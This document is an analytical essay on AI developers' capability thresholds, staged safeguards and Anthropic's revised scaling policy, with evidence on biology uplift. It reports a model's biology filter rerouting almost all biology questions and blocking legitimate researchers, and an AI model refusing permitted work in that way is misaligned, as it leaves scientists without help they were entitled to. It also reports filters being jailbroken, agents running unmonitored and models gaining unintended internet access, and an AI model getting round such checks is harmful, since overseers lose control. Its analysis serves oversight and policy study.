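Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 40-hour AI research tasks half the time needs special safeguards. It can run a cheap automated test every month, finish closer testing in another month, and build the safeguards in four. A full assessment takes 11 weeks, but it can run while the engineers are building. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses a trigger just after a monthly test, and six months pass before the safeguards for its successors are ready. The developer therefore has to start before the true horizon, the length of task a model can actually complete half the time, exceeds 12.6 hours.

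Neither test measures the true horizon exactly. If the cheap test can understate it by a factor of 1.5, its trigger should be 12.6/1.5, or about 8 hours. If closer testing can understate it by a factor of 1.25, its trigger should be about 10 hours.

| Stage | Evidence that starts it | Duty | Deadline | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer testing | The monthly test gives 8 hours or more | Use harder tasks, better scaffolding and an outside tester; repeat for each new model | Results within one month | Closer tests put the newest model below 8 hours |
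| Preparation | Closer tests give 10 hours or more | Build and attack-test the safeguards; begin a full assessment | Assessment in 11 weeks, safeguards in four months | The full assessment shows that the closer tests were wrong and the horizon is below 10 hours |
| Full safeguards | The full assessment cannot rule out 40 hours, and the model has completed at least one task of that length | Apply the safeguards to all outside use and to risky internal use | Before release, or within a week if the model is already in use | A stronger assessment, checked by an outside body, puts the whole 95% range below 40 hours |

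If the developer misses a testing deadline, the next stage begins as if the test results had triggered it. If it misses the deadline for the safeguards, it may not release a more capable model until they are ready.

Suppose the developer's best model has a true horizon of 9 hours in January, and the tests are accurate. The monthly test triggers closer testing, which confirms the 9-hour horizon in February. That is too low to start preparation, but by then a new model has reached 10.9 hours. Closer tests confirm this in March, and the developer starts preparing. It finishes in July, about seven weeks before its best model reaches 40 hours.

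Only the 12.6-hour figure follows from the arithmetic, and only if the pace continues. The rest are judgements:

- that 40 hours is the point at which the model becomes dangerous;
- how far each test might understate the horizon;
- that the assessment needs a 95% range and not a 90% or 99% one;
- that one completed 40-hour task is enough of a sign to justify the safeguards;
- which outside body checks the evidence for lifting them.

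The allowance for error could easily be the most important of these. METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 5.5 times its central estimate. A developer that allowed for an error of that size in its monthly test would have to start closer testing at 2.3 hours instead of 8. Poor measurement would account for most of that margin, so better tasks could spare the developer several months of unnecessary precaution.

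The requirement for a completed task is also debatable. Without it, a vague assessment would often be enough to trigger the full safeguards when few tasks are long enough. But a developer that never gives its model a 40-hour task will never see it complete one. The duty to use harder tasks must therefore include tasks at or above the threshold, with enough attempts to give the model a fair chance.

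### What a sudden jump would do

The ladder works if models improve in small steps. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 7 hours, too short to trigger any obligations, and a new training method triples that to 21 hours in the next model. Even if progress then returns to its usual pace, a developer that still spends a month on closer testing before four months of building safeguards will have models that reach the 40-hour threshold about seven weeks before the safeguards are ready. A sixfold jump would put the next model at 42 hours, above the threshold before anyone had begun to prepare.

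The developer can reduce the first gap to about three weeks by starting to build as soon as the monthly test gives a result far above 10 hours. It can cover the remaining gap by delaying release, which is another reason to test before release as well as at fixed dates. But delaying release does not protect the model's weights from theft or stop employees and automated systems from using the model inside the company. A developer that expects jumps in capability should therefore have the safeguards that take longest to build, particularly security, ready before the stage that requires them.

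An average score can also hide a large gain on a single problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months after Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 1.27 times a human baseline on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, up from 1.04. On one problem, Google DeepMind found that the newer model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. It stayed below the alert thresholds in both areas because its average on the research problems was too low and its results on other awareness tests were inconsistent.

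That may have been the right conclusion, since research and evasion both take many skills and a model is limited by its weakest one. But an alert based on averages will be late if one skill is enough to cause harm. A developer can guard against this by adding a trigger that requires only closer testing when a model makes an unusually large gain on any single test. Many of these gains will turn out to be harmless, so a heavier duty would be hard to justify.

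### When the early signals saturate

The tests in the first stage take little effort to run and are usually the easiest, so models pass them first. After that, every new model sets off the alert, so it no longer helps distinguish one model from another.

This was happening to Google DeepMind's hacking tests by November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, and Google DeepMind had already retired several other tests because they added little information. On a newer set, the model solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The older set therefore had little room left to show improvement. The newer set showed that the model was below a certain level, but not how far below. Even if the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the model's true success rate on such challenges could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

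An alert that every new model triggers does less harm as the first of several stages than as the only trigger. The developer has to run closer tests on every model, which is affordable, but the alert alone does not require the full safeguards. The more serious harm is lost warning time, because the developer learns nothing new until the preparation stage and then has to rely on closer tests that take longer. It should therefore write the next set of monthly tests while models still fail many of the current ones. Training compute, a cruder trigger that some laws use, cannot saturate in this way.

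### When a lower stage becomes a reason to wait

A company that has responded to a warning can point to the response as a reason not to do more. It may announce further testing, then further testing of the results, and never reach the stage that burdens it. It may also change the triggers. Anthropic's checkpoint replaced a duty to apply stronger safeguards with a duty to investigate. The change removed a future false alarm if the original threshold was set too low, as Anthropic concluded, but otherwise it removed a protection. An outsider can't easily tell which happened, because the same company set the threshold, judged it too low and chose its replacement.

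Google DeepMind's biology alert raises the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached this alert in 2025, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had also reached the main threshold. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on some biology questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting, yet it did not set off the alert. In between, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to give more weight to the harm a model would add in the real world and less to its abilities in isolation.

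The revised method may be better, because expected harm is closer to what the threshold is meant to prevent. Google DeepMind also kept its biology safeguards in place as a precaution, so the change had little immediate effect on users. But when an alert stops because the company has redefined it, that is not evidence that the danger has fallen. Under the current framework, Google DeepMind can also respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold.

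Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions of the framework in 23 months, and the April edition was still the newest in September. A developer that tests every six months could see the same threshold redefined several times as its models approach it.

Deadlines reduce the incentive to wait. In the worked ladder, a developer that never finishes its assessment must eventually adopt the full safeguards, so it gains nothing by delaying. The ladder could also require the developer to keep using an old trigger alongside a new one for two rounds of testing and to publish both results. If the results differed, outsiders would at least know that the alert had ended because of a change of definition, not a weaker model. A company could still abandon a voluntary ladder, but these requirements would make that decision visible.

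### When the results arrive after the next model

In the example that began in January, the developer starts its full assessment in March on a model with a horizon of 10.9 hours. When it finishes 11 weeks later, the company's best model has a horizon of about 21.5 hours. Even an accurate assessment of the first model may give the developer little reassurance about the second. The problem is worse for slower kinds of evidence. For example, the laboratory trial that Google DeepMind considered when assessing Gemini 3 Pro had used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

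An old result can still be useful if the buffer is large enough. At the current pace, a model with a horizon below 24.6 hours at the start of an 11-week assessment would have no successor above 40 hours by the end. The result could therefore cover the new models too, provided that quick tests showed no unexpected jump. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning when it applied its findings about Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it relied on a comparison of the two models rather than a forecast.

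Above 24.6 hours, an 11-week assessment can no longer clear the models the developer builds while it is running. The developer then has to assess faster, stop improving its models until the assessment is finished, or apply the safeguards without waiting for the result. The last option is the precautionary default again, except that the developer has already built and tested the safeguards, as the ladder required. If the alarm is false, the developer will only have used safeguards it didn't need.

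## Replacing fixed triggers with regular risk reports

A developer that adds obligations in stages still ties each one to a finding about what its model can do. Anthropic largely stopped doing this in February 2026. It had described its 2025 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company does not automatically have to stop when a model crosses a threshold. Instead, it publishes regular reports explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead.

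### The case against automatic triggers

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But in biology it could not show that the risk was either low or high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity", and its doubts weakened its case to others.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a fuller argument in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, let a company continue past a threshold if reckless rivals were doing so, provided it announced that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the proposal was mistaken because it assumed a single line that models would cross early enough to prevent serious danger, but late enough for a company to convince the world that the danger was real. Karnofsky expects a long gap between those two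 points. A company that paused at the start of it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

The later thresholds also called for safeguards that no single company could supply. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND judged this level of security, which it calls SL5, "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. According to Karnofsky, the company could not plausibly be ready by then unless it paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet,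 but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

A very burdensome duty can also distort the measurement that triggers it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough, because the opposite finding would have required a slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. But such pressure does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous, because an assessor can then defend either answer. The best argument for risk reports is that a company can more easily admit that a risk is high if the admission does not force it to stop.

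Ambiguity alone would not have justified the rewrite. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, applied them anyway, and found the burden reasonable. Even with perfect tests, it still could not have protected its model weights from the most capable states, and its rivals would have continued development. If all its rivals had agreed to stop at the same threshold, it could have handled the ambiguity with a precautionary default or with duties that took effect in stages. Anthropic no longer specifies its tests and safeguards far in advance because capabilities are hard to measure, but it dropped the promise to pause because of competition.

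### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

For known biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it expects to satisfy its recommendation. The two differ much more at the AI research threshold. There, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights even from top-tier states, which would probably require SL4, RAND's second-highest security level. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for problems,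 and publish what it finds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that SL4 now appears only among the recommendations.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. Karnofsky believes that such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record. In February, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological filters as all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological filters. The goal was probably not a formality, since Anthropic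 had expressed only "moderate confidence" in February, but Anthropic both chose the goal and decided that it had met it.

The risk reports come out every three to six months. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any new internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each danger, Anthropic sets out its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It then discusses whether it has crossed a threshold and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

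Anthropic also has to explain noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in the previous report. Karnofsky thinks this already restrains the company. Since it published a similar report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, staff considering a change to the filters have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

Several new models could appear in the six months between reports, so Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

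Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered its models as of 15 July. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he was grateful for this one because Anthropic had volunteered so much unflattering information. For example, it disclosed that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. A finding that a model was above or below a threshold would not have included either fact.

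In the report, uncertainty also changed a risk rating without creating any duty to act. Anthropic's argument about misaligned models supported a rating of "very low", but the company raised it one step to "low" in case the argument was wrong. Under a precautionary default, enough doubt would have required new safeguards.

### Marginal risk

A developer can judge its models by their absolute risk or by their marginal risk, which is how much they add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Marginal risk matters when one company decides whether to release a model. Withholding the model achieves little if an attacker can use an equally capable one elsewhere, but every company can make this argument at the same time.

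Suppose that five companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, and that an attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting the necessary help from each. An attacker who tries all five succeeds about 97% of the time. If one company adds safeguards that reduce the attacker's chance there to 10%, the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time. If all five add them, the attacker succeeds about 41% of the time. Each company could correctly report that its own safeguards would make little difference, since acting alone it would lower the risk by only about 2.5 percentage points, even though all five together would lower it by about 56.

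The argument is weaker for other dangers. If Anthropic's own model sabotages the company's research, the harm is no smaller because a rival's model might do the same elsewhere.

Anthropic has added some protection against relying too easily on marginal risk. If it determines that the absolute risk from the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve risk reports themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to proceed.

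These requirements apply only if Anthropic first reaches the uncomfortable conclusion that the absolute risk is high. If it can't tell, it does not have to publish the analysis of its competitors. The policy does not specify who determines whether marginal risk played a major role, and the two officers who approve an ordinary report get the first chance to decide that it did not.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

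Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, every competitor that has a model above the AI research threshold, or is close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In the second, Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a model above the threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

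Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 70% chance that no competitor will have such a model soon. It is probably well ahead, but with a 30% chance of being wrong, it would be hard to say it has clear evidence of that, so it has no duty to delay. If the promise were to delay unless there was clear evidence that a competitor would soon catch up, the same estimate would require a delay. The hypothetical developer of Heron faced the same choice of rule, but it was uncertain about its own model, while Anthropic has to estimate what its competitors are building in private.

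The duty to delay is also easier to end than to start. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing the lead is significant. A rumour about a rival's unreleased model might be enough to end the delay.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to determine whether this promise applies. Karnofsky describes the competitor commitments as more a signal of Anthropic's intentions than a solution to the coordination problem, and considers both their benefits and their drawbacks fairly small. He also explains why Anthropic did not promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors. Such a promise could force the company into a very damaging delay that nobody thought would help. That is a real drawback, but a company that has to delay only when it is certain of its lead may never have to delay.

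This question became less hypothetical on 10 November, when Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the expected models are close enough to count, the only remaining doubt about whether Anthropic must delay concerns its competitors.

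Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's unprotected release, OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. If it can't confirm the change, its safeguards stay in place. OpenAI also has the easier question to answer, because it can examine a model that a rival has released.

| Decision | What the company must establish | What happens if it cannot tell |
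|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays because it is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | It has no duty to delay |
| Anthropic delays to match careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety | It has no duty to delay |
| Anthropic tries to match a rival's better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement, at comparable or lower cost | It has no duty to match it |
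| The board and the Trust must approve a risk report | Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed | The two officers approve it |
| OpenAI relaxes its safeguards | Rigorous confirmation that a rival's release has changed the risks | The safeguards stay |

OpenAI's clause has weaknesses of its own, and Fortune reported criticism of it soon after OpenAI published it in April 2025. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This judgement covers only the risk that OpenAI's change would add, and the example of the five companies shows how small one company's contribution can look.

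Anthropic's older policies had a similar escape clause, which Williams and Freund show grew over time. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them because of a competitor. It now starts from weaker promises and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or if its competitors do more. If Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, it now defaults to the weaker promises, where it would previously have kept the strong safeguards.

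### Objections to the rewrite

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They expected the public to react less strongly if Anthropic admitted such risks in a report and released the model anyway than if it paused. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the reports. Better tests would not remove either concern, because both are about competition.

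They became more positive after studying the policy, particularly because they thought the roadmap and the risk reports helped to compensate for what Anthropic had dropped. They had also always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, so the loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its models added. They preferred that Anthropic admit it would not stop alone. This is a good argument against keeping a promise that nobody intends to honour, but it doesn't justify replacing it with as little as Anthropic did. Williams and Freund suggested that the company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval to release any model above a certain capability level, neither of which would have depended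 on what competitors did.

Their objection that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" is about measurement. Chris Painter of METR, which had seen an early draft of the policy, raised a related problem in remarks to TIME, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Painter described the change as a move into "triage mode", because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. Risk reports do not solve this problem, because they rely on the same tests and surveys that left the thresholds ambiguous. But they let outsiders see how weak the evidence is, as METR's review of the February report showed.

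Mowshowitz found similar weaknesses in the August report. Anthropic conceded several objections Mowshowitz would have made, but did not change its conclusions to reflect them. It also argued that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misbehaving model. Mowshowitz replied that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

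Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of "a meaningful breaking of a promise" in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He recalled more than a dozen conversations about whether the company could be trusted in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky had already said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Because Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, doing so did not break its written rules, but that right gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that because the company can change the policy's contents at any time, "the central principle is trust".

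Habryka had also predicted for years that Anthropic could not secure its model weights against states, and he remembered employees dismissing the warning. His prediction supports Anthropic's current claim that one company cannot provide such safeguards, but it also suggests that Anthropic could have known this when it made the promise.

People also disagreed about how well the existing safeguards work. Karnofsky counted the biological filters as a success of the old policy. Habryka estimated that people could get past any model's filters with about ten hours of effort, so the filters would barely slow a serious attacker. But the example behind his estimate involved a chemical weapon, which the filters were not meant to cover. One of the people who had found that example added that a later method defeated the biological filters after about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had since patched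 it. The biological filters were therefore harder to defeat than Habryka had thought, but a determined team could still do it.

Habryka concluded from the rewrite that "if-then commitments are dead" and that campaigners should seek immediate limits on AI development instead. Karnofsky disagreed because he had seen even less political support for immediate limits than for rules based on tests. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the older policies had depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. He said the new policy relied on transparency instead.

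If competition is the main obstacle, the obvious remedy is regulation that applies to every developer, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. Anthropic's chief executive has since done more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but argued in November that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments and audits, and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This partly answers Williams and Freund, although Anthropic's promises remain conditional until such a law exists.

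### Honouring a threshold that looks harmless to cross

In August, Mowshowitz raised a problem that better measurement would not solve. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz expected Anthropic or another leading company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expected the company to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have made good release decisions so far, but Mowshowitz still wanted companies to honour their thresholds even when they believed a particular crossing should not count.

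A company about to release a model will find it easy to persuade itself that crossing a threshold is harmless. A threshold that binds only when the company agrees with it adds nothing to the company's own judgement. Mowshowitz did not want the rules to be permanent, since nobody could risk writing a strict rule that could never be relaxed. But he thought companies should need much better reasons to relax a rule, especially when a model is about to cross it, and should accept some real drawbacks from following it even when it seems pointless.

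Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser promise is a worse one. But outsiders can seldom check the merits when the evidence is ambiguous, and the people who can are employees of the company that wants to proceed. Anthropic's revised definition of its AI research threshold took effect on 8 July, one week before the date its August risk report covered. The revision may have been an improvement, but the timing makes that harder for outsiders to believe.

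A company could meet part of both demands by applying the old threshold to any model already close to it and the new one only to later models. For a duty like ASL-3, this would at worst mean some months of unnecessary filters, a small burden for showing that the rules bind. With a duty to halt, the company could lose its position in the industry, so Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises is much stronger. Mowshowitz's principle also requires somebody to have established that the model crossed the threshold. In the zone of ambiguity nobody has, so a company that wants to honour its thresholds must first decide what to do when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed them.

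## What false alarms and missed crossings cost in biology and hacking

People who accept the same test results often disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed crossing is worse. Since 2025, companies have restricted models several times because of dangers in biology and hacking, and these cases give some evidence of the harm each mistake does.

### What novices achieved in a real laboratory

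Most of the evidence behind the biological classifications of 2025 came from written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps people do the work by hand. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

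Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory methods. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they used was not known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

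Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, though that was one of several comparisons.

The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

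Suppose a developer had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 70% chance that it had no effect. Learning that the difference was not significant should lower the 30% to about 22%. If doubling the odds counts as crossing the threshold, and the harm averted is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, then the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2%. At 22%, the developer should still apply them.

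The trial is much more informative about how many assisted novices succeed in total. Four of 77 succeeded, so the true completion rate under these conditions was probably below about 13%. A result like this would have ruled out that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, had crossed its threshold of 30% of assisted novices succeeding. It would not have ruled out crossing a threshold defined as a doubling of novices' success, so whether the same trial clears a model can depend on how the threshold is defined.

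After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks for a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, which would mean about two more successes for every 100 novices. People with AI also got further through the procedures and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. If those who didn't finish were only slow, some might have succeeded with more time.

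The participants may not have got all the help they could from the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Still, the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

### Larger effects at a computer

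Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

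Only ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and not, and only 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than an ordinary novice would. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

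| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | Average score 25% | Average score 63% |
| OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT agent, with safeguards on | Quiz about a toxin | Average score 44.7% | Average score 50.5% |
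| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |

The two largest effects came from paper and computer tasks, and the smallest from the hardest physical work. This may be because novices in a laboratory fail for reasons that a correct written answer doesn't fix, such as contaminating their cells or not recognising that the cells are unhealthy. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts find AI's contribution hard to quantify partly because of this kind of tacit knowledge and partly because biological data are uncertain and variable. A developer that relied only on written tests could therefore wrongly conclude that a model that scores well on them would make novices capable in the laboratory.

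### Whether the 2025 precaution was a false alarm

The laboratory trial is the best evidence so far that Anthropic and OpenAI acted early. Participants could use several of the best models of mid-2025 at once, without the classifiers that Anthropic added to Opus 4, yet few completed the core tasks. Those models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

This does not show that the models were below the companies' thresholds. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, so they did not test whether AI helps people acquire them or set up a laboratory. They also divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. These choices made the work easier than a real attempt would be, but the participants could not study outside their sessions and had weeks rather than the months an attacker might have. Hong and colleagues warn against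 treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

An average can also obscure the effect on the few determined attackers who would cause the harm, since they might be more skilled or persistent than a typical participant. OpenAI's outside experts had expected ChatGPT agent to help people with some laboratory experience more than it helped beginners, but the trial excluded most people with that experience.

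Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its tests used safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It also had not repeated the planning trial on Opus 4.6. It saves those expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 safeguards, and automatically applies the safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. This is sensible if the only aim is to choose safeguards, but it means the company rarely collects evidence that could reveal a false alarm about its strongest models.

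If the 2025 precaution was a false alarm, it may have been a fairly short one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and by August considered it able to give a malicious user significant help. If Opus 4 was below the threshold and Fable 5 was above it, the safeguards came at most about 13 months early. Anthropic could not consult a laboratory trial in May 2025, because Hong and colleagues published theirs nine months later. A false alarm can be reasonable if the developer acted on the best evidence it had.

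### What biology filters cost researchers

A filter on a dangerous model can still block harmless questions. The downside of a biological precaution therefore depends both on whether the model has crossed the threshold and on how precisely the developer can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

The launch of Fable 5 was an extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, using a classifier to send them to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

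Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch of Fable 5 brought a backlash from AI researchers, because Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery while rerouting biological and chemical research questions. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. Most of the improvement was for people asking about symptoms, test results or coursework, and for health professionals with clinical questions.

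Professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development, which are among the fields where a better model could do the most good. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results obtained partly with the company's Mythos models, while the company was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model. Anthropic's own scientists could use these models for work that outside scientists could not.

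Vetted access reduces this burden, but not equally for everyone. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters, and users with US security clearances could have unfiltered access on government networks. Only a few hundred other people had exemptions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic has since opened, through which researchers can apply. A small laboratory without security staff or a company lawyer may still find it harder to apply than a large firm does.

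The filters also use computing power and staff time, though the published figures cover only part of this. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, but that monitoring covered agents doing all kinds of work, so a narrow biology filter may need much less. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them cheaper to run and harder to evade. It also pays up to $45,000 for a new way past them that works across many questions, and more than 100 people a month were looking for one.

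A correct block can be hard to tell from a mistaken one. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems refused to help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic classed this as misuse, but scientists also apply for grants to do risky research. Without knowing who applied, an outsider can't tell whether the filter stopped an attacker or a researcher whose project was too dangerous for Anthropic to assist.

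### Eleven months without the filters

A developer can correctly decide that a model needs safeguards but fail to apply them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had never run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, and lasted until April 2026.

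Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models with the filters off and had about 133 million exchanges with them. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking a known biological weapon. Anthropic thought that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example testing models for weaknesses.

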